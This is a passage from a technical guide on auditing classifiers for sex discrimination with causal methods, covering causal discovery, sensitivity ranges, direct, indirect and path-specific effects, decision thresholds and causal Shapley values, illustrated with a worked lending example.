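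None of these methods can distinguish between graphs that imply the same pattern of related and unrelated variables, so they cannot settle the argument about sex and hours in the running example. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) simulated 100,000 rows from a known graph with seven arrows. PC, FCI and GES found all seven connections but could determine the direction of only four, and more rows would not have helped. LiNGAM directed all seven correctly when the noise was uniform but failed when it was Gaussian. It also assumes linear relationships and cannot handle tables that mix numbers with categories, as most tables of personal data do.

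Causal discovery algorithms disagree on real fairness data. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the Adult dataset. PC drew a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths, for example through marital status and hours. GES found a direct path from sex but none from race. FCI could not fully direct any path from sex, race or age.

Binkytė and colleagues had run the same three algorithms on fewer columns of Adult, and none produced a direct arrow from sex to income. The choice of columns and settings can evidently matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

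These differences change the estimated effects. In the GES graph of Binkytė and colleagues, the total effect of sex on income is 0.196 if sex affects age and 0.157 if age affects sex. Neither direction is literally possible, but the second treats age as a confounder, which is the sensible choice. In the PC and FCI graphs, the indirect discrimination attributed to age and marital status ranges from −0.003 to 0.184, depending on how the researchers direct two edges whose direction the algorithms left undecided.

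Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, use a language model to help build the causal graph. On Adult, they report total effects of sensitive attributes on salary of 0.008 with their method, 0.386 with PC and 0.214 with GES. They present their sparser graph as an advantage, but nobody knows the true graph for Adult, so the small effect is not evidence that their method is accurate.

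Comparisons with expert graphs are also discouraging. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared four algorithms with a medical expert's graph for the records of 299 heart failure patients. The algorithms found between 6 and 10 of the expert's 27 connections. Sorting the columns by FCI's graph instead of the expert's turned every mediator except one into a confounder. The direct effect of gender on death changed from −6.9% to +3.2%, and the indirect effect from −4.5% to +5.0%. The reclassification is more worrying than the sign changes, which could be noise because the standard deviations under the expert graph exceeded 39%. The expert graph is an imperfect standard, since it came from one person and contains loops.

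Some researchers judge a discovered graph by whether it can generate realistic data. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) applies this test to several datasets. On Adult, PC succeeded 40% of the time, while GES and a third algorithm did significantly better. The test can expose a bad graph, but two graphs that differ only in the direction of one arrow may generate identical data.

Background knowledge helps more than a better algorithm. *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning* reports that adding knowledge naturally available in fairness problems makes both the graphs and the fairness assessments that use them more accurate. Valério and colleagues show how much a simple piece of such knowledge can change the result of a fairness assessment. They trained three classifiers on the Adult dataset without the gender column, ran a discovery algorithm on ten random resamples of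 the data, and collected all the graphs the algorithm allowed. For each graph, they estimated what each person's features would have been had their gender been different, and counted how many decisions changed.

With no restrictions on the arrows, the result suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. Requiring age, native country, race and sex to come before all the other columns changed the result to a confident finding of unfairness to women. The remaining graphs agreed more on whether there was discrimination, even though the individual arrows were less certain than before.

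That confidence depends on the restrictions being right. In a simulation by Valério and colleagues, a logistic regression changed its decision for 58% of the people it had refused (95% interval 50% to 67%) when the analyst required only that the attribute come first. When the analyst also forbade one arrow from the attribute, the figure was 0.4% (0% to 7%). These intervals take the analyst's assumptions as given, so a wrong assumption can produce a narrow interval around a wrong number. The algorithm they used also assumes no hidden common causes and no selection bias, and Adult clearly has selection bias.

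For an auditor, discovery is most useful as a check on a detailed graph. If two columns are strongly related in the data but the graph has no path between them, the graph is missing something. The standard fairness model can't be checked this way. No dataset can contradict it, because it connects every pair of groups and so doesn't imply that any of them are unrelated.

### Reporting a range

When outside evidence does not settle the graph, the auditor should compute the effect under each defensible graph and report all the results. A graph is not defensible if any of its arrows run backward in time or if it contradicts what the auditor knows about how the dataset was produced. Zanna and colleagues admit that there is no universal rule for where to stop. An audit of Adult might reasonably include one graph with a recoded spouse column as a mediator and another with it as a confounder.

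Two graphs are often the extremes of a continuum. In the running example, sex causes the whole 0.4 difference in long hours under the effect graph and none of it under the recruitment graph, but the truth may lie in between. If sex causes d of this difference and a hidden confounder accounts for the rest, the total effect of sex is 0.6d for A, 0.1 + 0.5d for B and −0.2 + 0.5d for C.

| Part of the hours difference due to hidden confounding | d | A | B | C |
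|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

This sensitivity analysis shows which findings hold despite hidden confounding and how much confounding would overturn the others. B favors people with S = 1 in every row, so the auditor can report that without settling the argument about hours. The finding for A is less secure. If the auditor regards an effect below 0.05 as negligible, A passes only if hidden confounding explains at least 79% of the difference in hours.

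The auditor can then ask whether a confounder that strong is plausible. To calculate the difference in hours that two recruitment channels create between the sexes, the auditor multiplies the difference in how often each sex comes through the first channel by the difference between the channels in the share of people with long hours. The channels in the original recruitment graph were very lopsided, with S = 1 for 90% of people in one and 10% in the other, so they create a difference of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the lender can show that the split was no worse than 70% and 30%, the channels explain a difference of at most 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, provided their hours differ no more than in the original graph. Sex then raises A's average score by at least 0.12, assuming no other hidden confounder.

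Real datasets need more elaborate methods. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, derive upper and lower bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects for a given strength of hidden confounding. The analyst has to choose that strength and defend the choice. If it is high enough, the bounds are certain to contain the true effects. Wide bounds mean the result is sensitive to variables missing from the data.

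Biases in the data, including measurement biases, can threaten an audit even without hidden confounding. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined how such biases affect the most common non-causal fairness measures. Across 14 standard datasets and three kinds of classifier, even minor biases could undermine an assessment. An auditor should therefore vary the assumptions behind the group gap as well, for example by checking how the result would change if some people's sex or hours were recorded incorrectly.

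Zanna and colleagues propose reporting the audit in a "Causal Card", which lists the claim, the graphs considered, the assumptions and known omissions, how well the claim holds up across the alternatives, and what the institution did in response. The card also labels the claim stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. In the running example, "sex influences B's scores in favor of people with S = 1" is stable across the table above, while "sex influences A's scores" is assumption-sensitive. Nobody has yet tested whether auditors or managers use such cards well.

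A negative finding needs careful wording. "We found no path from sex to the score in this graph" describes only one graph, but a manager can easily shorten it to "sex does not affect the score". For A, the auditor could write that sex raises the average score by 0 to 0.24, depending on how much of the difference in hours comes from recruitment. The auditor could add that the lender's records of which channel each applicant came through would narrow the range.

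## Computing the total, direct and indirect effect of sex on the output

With a causal graph, an auditor can split the group gap into a part that sex causes and a part that it doesn't, then split the causal part into effects along different paths to the output. The calculation is short if the auditor can run the classifier. The results can still mislead because effects along different paths can cancel out, and an effect on scores can look very different once the lender turns the scores into decisions.

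### How the effects add up to the group gap

Let f(s, m, z) be the score of a person with sex s, mediators m and confounders z, and let M(s') be the values the person's mediators would take if their sex were s'. The auditor can combine one sex with the mediator values for the other, as in f(1, M(0), Z). *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) compares this mixture to wearing a nicotine patch, which gives a person the nicotine of a smoker and the smoke exposure of a non-smoker.

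| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total effect | E[f(1, M(1), Z)] − E[f(0, M(0), Z)] |
| Natural direct effect | E[f(1, M(0), Z)] − E[f(0, M(0), Z)] |
| Natural indirect effect | E[f(0, M(1), Z)] − E[f(0, M(0), Z)] |
| Spurious part | Group gap − total effect |

A natural direct effect leaves each person's mediators at the values they would have had anyway, whereas a controlled direct effect sets everyone's mediators to the same value, for example by entering long hours in every row. Nabi and Shpitser find the natural direct effect in a 1996 ruling by an American appeals court, which asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race or sex had been different and "everything else had been the same".

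In the effect graph, hours are the only mediator and there are no confounders, so four averages are enough. For classifier C, whose score is 0.4 − 0.2S + 0.5H, they are:

| | Hours as if S = 0 (30% long) | Hours as if S = 1 (70% long) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex entry 0 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Sex entry 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.55 = −0.20, the indirect effect is 0.75 − 0.55 = +0.20, and the total effect is 0.55 − 0.55 = 0. In the recruitment graph, hours are a confounder, so there is no indirect effect.

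| | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Total | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, effect graph | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B, effect graph | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C, effect graph | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| A, recruitment graph | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B, recruitment graph | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C, recruitment graph | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The direct effect is the same in both graphs, but the 0.20 that hours contribute to C's gap is an indirect effect in one and spurious in the other.

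The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the three formulas simply add a term for sex to a term for hours. They don't add up when the two interact, meaning that a person's sex changes how much their hours count. Thresholds often create interactions. Suppose the lender approves only applicants whom C scores at 0.8 or more, which requires both S = 0 and long hours. The approval rates in the effect graph are then:

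| | Hours as if S = 0 | Hours as if S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex entry 0 | 30% | 70% |
| Sex entry 1 | 0% | 0% |

The total effect is −30 points. The direct effect is also −30 points, but the indirect effect is +40, so their sum is +10. The mismatch arises because longer hours help only applicants whose sex entry is 0. To get the right total, the auditor has to measure the indirect effect in reverse, keeping the sex entry at 1 and changing hours from M(1) to M(0). This reversed indirect effect is E[f(1, M(0), Z)] − E[f(1, M(1), Z)], which here is 0. The general rule, which Plečko and Bareinboim prove, is

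group gap = direct effect − reversed indirect effect + spurious part

When there is no interaction, reversing the indirect effect only flips its sign, so subtracting it is the same as adding the ordinary one.

Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) reverses the direct effect instead. The total is then the ordinary indirect effect of 40 points minus the reversed direct effect of 70, which again gives −30. The direct penalty for S = 1 is 30 points if people work the hours that go with S = 0, and 70 points if they work the hours that go with S = 1. An auditor who finds such a difference should report both figures.

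All these definitions change a person's sex by outside intervention and leave the person's background unchanged. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) develops an alternative that keeps the causal laws fixed, so a different sex has to result from a different background. In the recruitment graph, that could mean a different recruitment channel, which would usually come with different hours. A could then have a non-zero backtracking effect even though its natural effects are all 0.

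### The formula for a known classifier

Every effect above is a difference between averages of the form E[f(s, M(s'), Z)]. The auditor can't observe M(s') for people whose sex is not s', but can compute the average in four steps.

1. The score is a fixed function of its inputs, so the average is the sum of f(s, m, z) × P(M(s') = m, Z = z) over all values of m and z.
2. The joint probability equals P(M(s') = m | z) × P(z).
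3. Assume that among people with the same confounders, sex is unrelated to the potential values of the mediators. Then P(M(s') = m | z) is the same for everyone with confounders z as for those who actually have S = s'.
4. For people who have S = s', the recorded mediators are M(s'), so the probability is simply P(m | s', z).

The result is

E[f(s, M(s'), Z)] = Σ f(s, m, z) × P(m | s', z) × P(z)

The auditor averages the classifier's scores over the distribution of confounders in the data and the distribution of mediators among people with sex s' and the same confounder values. Only step 3 is a causal assumption, namely that no hidden factor links sex to the mediators. The data must also contain people with S = s' for every value of z, which fails when household role is a confounder and no women are recorded as husbands.

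This example has both a confounder and a mediator. Suppose the lender recorded which of two recruitment channels each person came through. Half came through each channel, and S = 1 for 70% of people in the first and 30% in the second.

| Share working long hours | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First channel | 65% | 85% |
| Second channel | 15% | 35% |

In the file as a whole, 30% of people with S = 0 and 70% of those with S = 1 still work long hours. But if everyone had S = 1, the share would be the plain average of 85% and 35%, which is 60%, and if everyone had S = 0, it would be 40%. A adds 0.6 for long hours, so the total effect of sex on its score is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, all of it indirect. The other 0.12 of A's gap is spurious.

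### Why a loan officer is harder to audit

Analysts use nearly the same formula to study decisions by people, but replace f(s, m, z) with E[Y | s, m, z], the average decision in the data. This substitution requires much stronger assumptions. Nabi and Shpitser assume that, given the confounders, there is no hidden link between sex and the mediators, between the decision and either sex or the mediators, or between the decision's potential values and the mediators' potential values under a different sex. With a known classifier, the last two assumptions hold automatically, because the score cannot vary once the auditor has fixed all the inputs.

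A loan officer can show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose hours follow the mechanism described earlier, in which each person has a random number U between 0 and 1 and works long hours if U is below 0.3 + 0.4S. Let a low U mean that the person is ambitious. The officer interviews applicants, judges their ambition perfectly and approves everyone with U below 0.5, ignoring both sex and hours. Half of each sex gets a loan, and sex has no effect on anyone's result. An analyst who has a record of sex, hours and decisions, but not of ambition, sees this:

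| Approval rate | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long hours | 100% | 71% |
| Short hours | 29% | 0% |

Among people who work the same hours, those with S = 1 do much worse, because only the most ambitious people with S = 0 work long hours, whereas less ambitious people with S = 1 do too. The formula gives a direct effect of −0.29 and an indirect effect of +0.29, although both are zero. If the lender used a classifier, the same hidden ambition would not bias the result, because the auditor would compute the effect of the sex entry from the classifier instead of estimating it from past decisions.

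An analyst can also choose the wrong statistical model for human decisions. In a simulation by Nabi and Shpitser, the true direct effect was about 3.0, but a badly specified outcome model gave 2.7. They then adjusted the model until its estimated effect lay between −0.5 and 0.5, but a more robust estimator still gave an effect of 3.07.

*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) adds a known classifier to the causal graph as one more variable, with arrows from its inputs and no random noise. The analyst then needs a causal model only for the inputs. The resulting effects describe the classifier, not the world it predicts. In one of the paper's simulations, parents' income lowers graduates' salaries directly and raises them through school funding. But when a random forest was trained on the data, the direct effect of income on its predictions was positive.

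The auditor loses these advantages if some of the classifier's inputs are missing from the file, as with COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Nabi and Shpitser had neither the program nor all of its inputs, so they approximated it with their own model. They estimated that a white defendant's odds of a high-risk rating would have been 2.1 times higher had he been Black, apart from any effect through prior convictions. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) also found a significant direct effect of race on the program's scores. But according to Nabi and Shpitser, COMPAS does not use race as an input. If so, race cannot have a direct effect once the graph includes every input, and the estimates must reflect either inputs that the public data lack, such as family history, or errors in the analysis.

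### Running the simulation

With dozens of columns, summing over every combination of mediators is impractical, so the auditor simulates the formula instead. To find the total effect:

1. For each mediator, fit a model that predicts it from its direct causes in the graph.
2. Copy the file and set sex to 1 in every row.
3. Go through the mediators in graph order, causes before effects, and replace each value with a random draw from its fitted model, given the new values of its causes.
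4. Run the classifier on the new rows and average the output.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with sex set to 0, and subtract.

Mazhar and Galhotra built a similar procedure into their testing tool, CAFÉ. The standard fairness model does not specify the order of the mediators. If the auditor has drawn only that model, the mediators can be updated in any order to compute the total effect, provided that each mediator's model uses sex, the confounders and all the mediators already updated.

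The random draw in step 3 matters when the output is a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, sex changes C's approval rate by 40 points in the effect graph. An auditor who entered each sex's average hours, 0.7 and 0.3, instead of drawing 0 or 1 would get a score of 0.55 for both sexes, so everyone would pass and the effect would seem to be zero.

For the direct effect, the auditor skips step 3 and changes only the sex entry. The resulting change in output, averaged over all rows, is the input influence from the earlier sections. Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one input varies, display this quantity. They call it a natural direct effect, but this quantity keeps each person's mediators at their recorded values, whereas the definition above uses M(0) for everybody. The difference matters only when there is an interaction.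 For C with the threshold at 0.8, changing the sex entry in all rows gives −50 points, halfway between the two direct effects of −30 and −70.

The auditor can also change S only in the rows of people with S = 0. This gives the direct effect for that group, one of several group-specific effects that Plečko and Bareinboim define. It requires neither a model of the mediators nor a decision about which columns are mediators and which are confounders, because all those columns keep their values. The direct effect on a known classifier's output is therefore much easier to defend than the indirect effect.

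Auditors can often avoid modeling the mediators. If there are no confounders, the people with S = 0 already have the mediators M(0), so running the classifier on their rows with the sex entry set to 0 and then to 1 produces two of the four averages. The rows with S = 1 produce the other two. If there are confounders, the auditor weights each row by 1 / P(s' | z), where s' is the person's recorded sex, so that each group has the same mix of confounders as the whole file. In the example with two channels, rows with S = 1 get a weight of 1/0.7 in the first channel and 1/0.3 in the second. The weighted average of A for S = 1 is then 0.56, which matches the formula.

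Weighting requires a model of how sex depends on the confounders, and simulation requires a model of the mediators. Nabi and Shpitser describe an estimator that combines these two models with a model of the outcome and gives the right answer in large samples if any two of the three are correct. In an audit, the outcome model is the classifier itself, so it is exactly correct, and only one of the other two models has to be correct.

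The auditor can get a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new file of the same size from the rows, with replacement, then refitting the mediator models or weights and recomputing the effects. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from perhaps a thousand repetitions. The classifier stays the same because it is the object of the audit. For a file of 1,000 people split evenly by sex, the interval for A's indirect effect would run from about 0.21 to 0.27. B's direct effect would have no sampling error, since changing the sex entry adds exactly 0.10 in every row. These intervals do not account for uncertainty about the causal graph.

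Unlike the averages, claims about individuals depend on which people would change their hours. Under the mechanism with U, changing S from 0 to 1 raises C's score for 40% of people. If each person's hours under one sex were instead unrelated to their hours under the other, the score would rise by 0.3 for 49% of people, fall by 0.2 for 42% and fall by 0.7 for 9%. The average change would still be 0, and the file fits both mechanisms equally well.

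### Effects along single paths

An auditor may object to only some of the indirect routes. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of an agency hiring construction workers. Gender may affect hiring directly, or indirectly through the number of children an applicant has or through a test of physical strength. They consider the route through the strength test acceptable for such a job and the other two unacceptable. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise treats the choice of unfair paths as a matter of ethical standards and context, so the auditor has to justify that choice separately from the graph.

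To measure the effect of sex along one path, the auditor changes sex along that path and keeps it at a baseline everywhere else. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes a simulation with two passes that use the same random background values. In the first pass, the auditor sets sex to its baseline value and computes every variable in graph order. In the second, the auditor sets sex to its new value and recomputes each variable, using second-pass values for causes that connect to it along the chosen path and first-pass values for all its other causes.

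Suppose a survey shows that 80% of people with S = 1 and 20% of those with S = 0 are offered long shifts (O = 1). The chance of working long hours is 0.2 + 0.1S + 0.5O, which gives the usual 70% for S = 1 and 30% for S = 0. To find how much sex affects A's score through offers, the auditor takes S = 0 as the baseline and changes sex only where it affects offers. The share with an offer rises from 20% to 80%, the share working long hours rises from 30% to 60%, and A's average score rises from 0.38 to 0.56. Offers therefore account for 0.18 of the indirect effect of 0.24, and the arrow straight from sex to hours accounts for the other 0.06. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, use a linear model in which the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Here that product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18.

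Splitting the indirect effect requires further assumptions. If ambition affected both offers and hours and the survey did not record it, the total of 0.24 would still be right, but the split between 0.18 and 0.06 could be wrong. Some paths cannot be separated even without hidden causes. Suppose a classifier used both shift offers and hours as inputs, and the auditor wanted only the part of the offers' effect that runs through hours. The auditor would have to combine the offer a person gets with S = 0 and the hours that follow from the offer the same person gets with S = 1. No dataset records both offers for one person. The average effect could still be computed if the classifier added the contributions of the two inputs, but in general the data are consistent with a range of answers. *PC-Fairness* (2019) gives a method for computing bounds on the effect in such cases.

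Another approach is to switch the mediators from one sex's values to the other's one at a time, and credit each mediator with the resulting change. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* does this for the Adult census data. In its second analysis, occupation accounted for about three quarters of the small indirect effect and weekly hours for the rest. These shares can depend on the order of switching. The paper proves that the order does not matter if the model is linear and the mediators are unrelated once sex and the confounders are known. Occupation and hours are unlikely to meet the second condition.

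Nabi and Shpitser also analyzed the Adult data, counting as unfair both the direct effect of sex and every path that starts with its effect on marital status. In their model of income, a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times higher if sex had affected her along those paths as it affects a man. Removing the sex column left the model's accuracy at 82% and did not remove the effect. When they constrained this odds ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell to 72%, partly because their method stops using each person's own marital status, education and job.

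Chiappa and Gillam keep more of that information by estimating the part of each person's mediators that sex and the other causes do not explain. They then recompute the mediators, setting sex to a baseline value along the unfair paths only. With the same columns and graph, they reached about 79% accuracy at one stage of training, but it fell to 74% with further training. An auditor can use rows corrected this way to estimate the score a particular woman would have received without the unfair paths, though the estimate depends on the model of the mediators being right for her, not only on average.

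### Auditing scores or decisions

Turning scores into decisions can change an effect's size, sign and causal path. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that in the past hired 49% of women and 51% of men. A model trained on those decisions gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

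C is less simple because it has two opposing effects. In the effect graph, these produce the following effects on approval rates. The indirect column shows the reversed indirect effect with its sign changed, so that the direct and indirect effects in each row sum to the total effect.

| Output of C | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Approval, threshold 0.3 | −0.70 | +0.40 | −0.30 |
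| Approval, threshold 0.5 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Approval, threshold 0.8 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

Average scores are equal, but at a threshold of 0.5 the approval rate is 40 points higher for people with S = 1, and the whole difference comes through hours. At the other two thresholds, people with S = 1 have the lower approval rate. In the recruitment graph, the 40-point difference at 0.5 is entirely spurious, but the lender's approval rates are just as unequal.

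Plečko and Bareinboim separate the effects introduced by the threshold from those already in the score. They subtract each person's score from their decision, counted as 1 or 0, and compute the direct, indirect and spurious parts of this difference too. For C with a threshold of 0.5, the direct effect of sex on the score is −0.20, and the threshold cancels it by adding +0.20. The indirect effect on the score is +0.20, and the threshold doubles it to +0.40. When they applied the method to COMPAS, a threshold of 50% had a pronounced influence on all three parts.

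They argue that this separation matters for business necessity. If a score is the best possible prediction of the real outcome and the graph's assumptions hold, the attribute has the same effects on the score as on the outcome. The score then passes on a difference that already exists, and the lender's threshold creates the rest of the difference in decisions. Under what they call weak business necessity, a lender may pass on the existing difference along an exempt path but may not let the threshold change it. Strong business necessity permits both. Courts have not adopted this distinction, but an auditor can use it to ask precisely whether a lender that is allowed to consider hours is also allowed to double their effect.

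Whether to audit scores or decisions depends on how the lender uses the classifier. If the lender applies one fixed threshold, the decisions are what affect applicants, and the auditor should compute the effects at that threshold. The scores matter more if they set interest rates, if employees see them, or if the lender sometimes moves the threshold. Computing the effects over a range of thresholds takes little extra work once the simulated rows exist, and for C it would show that the disadvantaged group changes with the threshold.

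Either choice can miss effects that cancel within an average, as C's direct and indirect effects do. A direct effect can also be zero because opposite effects in different groups cancel. In an example by Plečko and Bareinboim, a startup is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man with the same education, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. Half of the applicants are young, so the natural direct effect of gender is exactly 0. But the women tend to be younger than the men, so the direct effect for the women who applied is a disadvantage of 3.6 points. Computing the effect separately for each age group would show the 20-point difference in each direction.

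## Shapley values computed from a causal graph

Total, direct and indirect effects describe how one attribute influences the average score. A lender may also want to know how sex ranks against income, age and a dozen other columns, or a rejected applicant may ask what produced her own score. Marginal SHAP can do both, but it gives no credit to a feature that acts only through other features. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) uses a model that predicts lung cancer to distinguish two questions. Why the model made a prediction concerns the inputs it uses, while what caused the prediction also covers the causes of those inputs. For the second question, an auditor can compute Shapley values from a causal graph.

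### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and change only v(T), the expected score when the auditor knows the features in T:

v(T) = E[ f(X) | do(X_T = x_T) ]

The auditor sets the features in T to the person's values. Any other features that T affects change in response, and the rest keep their usual distribution.

Take classifier A, with the score 0.2 + 0.6H, and a person with S = 1 and H = 1. In the effect graph, setting everyone's sex to 1 raises the share of long hours to 70% and the average score from 0.50 to 0.62. Setting everyone's hours to 1 gives a score of 0.80 whatever their sex. The causal Shapley value of sex is therefore

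φ(sex) = ½ × (0.62 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.80) = 0.06

and hours get the other 0.24. In the recruitment graph, setting sex does not change anyone's hours, so v(sex) stays at 0.50. Sex gets 0 and hours get 0.30.

| Person with S = 1, H = 1 | Sex, effect graph | Hours, effect graph | Sex, recruitment graph | Hours, recruitment graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.2 + 0.6H | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.30 |
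| B = 0.2 + 0.1S + 0.5H | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C = 0.4 − 0.2S + 0.5H | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

The values in the recruitment columns are the same as those from marginal SHAP. In the effect graph, A's values match conditional SHAP, but B's do not. Conditional SHAP gives sex 0.09 for B because seeing that someone works long hours makes S = 1 more likely, whereas setting someone's hours does not change their sex.

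Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct and an indirect part. Whenever the formula adds sex to the known features, the auditor first changes only the sex entry. The resulting change in the expected score is the direct part. The auditor then lets the unknown features respond to the changed entry, and the further change in the expected score is the indirect part. For B, if sex comes first, the direct part is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 and the indirect part is 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. If hours come first, the direct part is again 0.05, but the indirect part is 0 because hours are already fixed. Averaging the two orders splits B's 0.10 into 0.05 direct and 0.05 indirect. C's −0.05 consists of −0.10 direct and +0.05 indirect.

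In 2019, Frye, Rowat and Feige had proposed another way to use causal knowledge. Their asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The effect graph allows only one order, sex and then hours, so in A sex gets the whole 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 and hours get 0.18. In B each feature gets 0.15, and in C sex gets 0.

### Four graphs with the same data

Frye, Rowat and Feige fill in unknown features conditionally. Heskes and colleagues point out that the choice of orders is separate from the choice between observing and intervening, so an auditor can combine them freely. They compare the combinations on the four earlier graphs, which all produce the same data. *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, by their co-author Bucur, arranges the results in a grid. The grid below is filled in with A's values for sex.

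| Value of sex in A (S = 1, H = 1) | Sex affects hours | Hours affect sex | Common cause | Each affects the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 0.12 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Causal | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Asymmetric causal | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

The second and fourth graphs make sense for other features but not for sex and hours. For example, hotel bookings may depend on the season, which also affects the temperature, and obesity and sleep apnea can each make the other worse.

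Marginal and conditional SHAP do not use the graph. Asymmetric conditional values distinguish some of the graphs, but they assign sex a value of 0.06 when sex and hours share a common cause, even though changing a person's sex would then not change their hours or their score. Only the two causal versions assign sex zero in that case and a positive value when sex affects hours.

### Why sex gets a quarter of its total effect

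The total effect of sex on A's score in the effect graph is 0.24, but the causal Shapley value is only 0.06 because the total effect is halved twice.

The first comes from comparing the person with the average of the file, as marginal SHAP does. Half of the people already have S = 1, so setting S = 1 for everyone changes the average by only half of the total effect, or 0.12.

The second halving comes from averaging over orders. When hours come first, sex can no longer change A's output, so that order contributes 0 and the average falls to 0.06. Asymmetric values skip this step. In the effect graph, an auditor can recover the total effect from them by subtracting the value for people with S = 0 from the value for people with S = 1: 0.12 − (−0.12) = 0.24.

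The second halving is more troublesome because it applies only to indirect effects. In B, sex has a direct effect of 0.10 and an indirect effect of 0.20, but the two parts of its causal Shapley value are equal. In C, the direct and indirect effects cancel, so the total effect is zero, yet people with S = 1 get a causal Shapley value of −0.05 for sex. A causal Shapley value of zero is also not evidence that sex has no total effect. For a classifier with the score 0.3 − 0.1S + 0.5H, the total effect of sex is +0.10, but its causal Shapley value is exactly 0 for everyone in the file.

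Asymmetric values have a different weakness, which is that adding a causal arrow with no effect can change them even when the data and model stay the same. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that returns 1 when two yes-or-no features differ and 0 when they match. The features are independent, and each is 1 half of the time. Knowing only one feature doesn't change the expected output, so whichever comes second gets all the credit, and averaging both orders gives each feature ¼ when the output is 1. If an analyst adds an arrow of strength zero from the first feature to the second, the first must always come first. The asymmetric values then become 0 for the first feature and ½ for the second, while the symmetric causal values stay at ¼ each.

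This objection matters less for sex than for most features. The jump requires an interaction between the features, which A, B and C don't have. Sex also comes before working hours, and Heskes and colleagues accept that asymmetric values may be preferable when there is a clear order in time. In their example, the first feature's value of 0 is also correct as a measure of its total effect. It is misleading only if read to mean that the model ignores the feature.

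### What the auditor has to supply

A complete causal graph is rarely available, so Heskes and colleagues require only that the auditor sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state whether the features in each group are related through a common cause or because they affect one another. The software then fills in unknown features group by group. In a common-cause group, it samples each unknown feature conditional on the earlier groups only. If the features in a group affect one another, it also conditions on the known features in that group.

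Marginal SHAP and conditional SHAP are special cases of Shapley values computed from a causal graph. Putting all features into a single group with a common cause gives marginal SHAP, and putting them into a single group of mutual influence gives conditional SHAP. An auditor who uses either method on data with correlated features therefore gets the same values that a rather implausible causal assumption would give.

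The standard fairness model fits this scheme fairly well. Sex and the confounders form a common-cause group, and the mediators form a later one. The auditor still has to specify how the mediators are related, which the total effect does not require. Suppose the file has a column for shift offers, which A ignores, and sex affects hours only through those offers. Sex gets credit only when it comes before both offers and hours, which happens in a third of the orders, so its value drops from 0.06 to 0.04. If sex affected offers and hours separately, its value would stay at 0.06. The total effect is 0.24 in both cases.

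Heskes and colleagues tested their bike rental example on real data from Washington, D.C., with a boosted-tree model and seven features. They assumed that the date could affect the weather but not the reverse. For two 13-degree days, one in October and one in December, marginal SHAP attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature, asymmetric Shapley values mostly to season, and causal Shapley values to both. The example shows that the choice of method changes the explanation, but it doesn't show which explanation is better. Heskes and colleagues call for user studies to find out.

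Their software drew unknown features from a normal distribution fitted to the training data. That is reasonable for temperature and wind speed but poorly suited to sex or marital status, so an auditor would need a different model for those columns. The auditor can also compute the Shapley values under several graphs. Bucur mentions that Banerjee and colleagues used three plausible partial graphs in a study of COVID-19 in the United States.

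### Sharing credit between a cause and its effect

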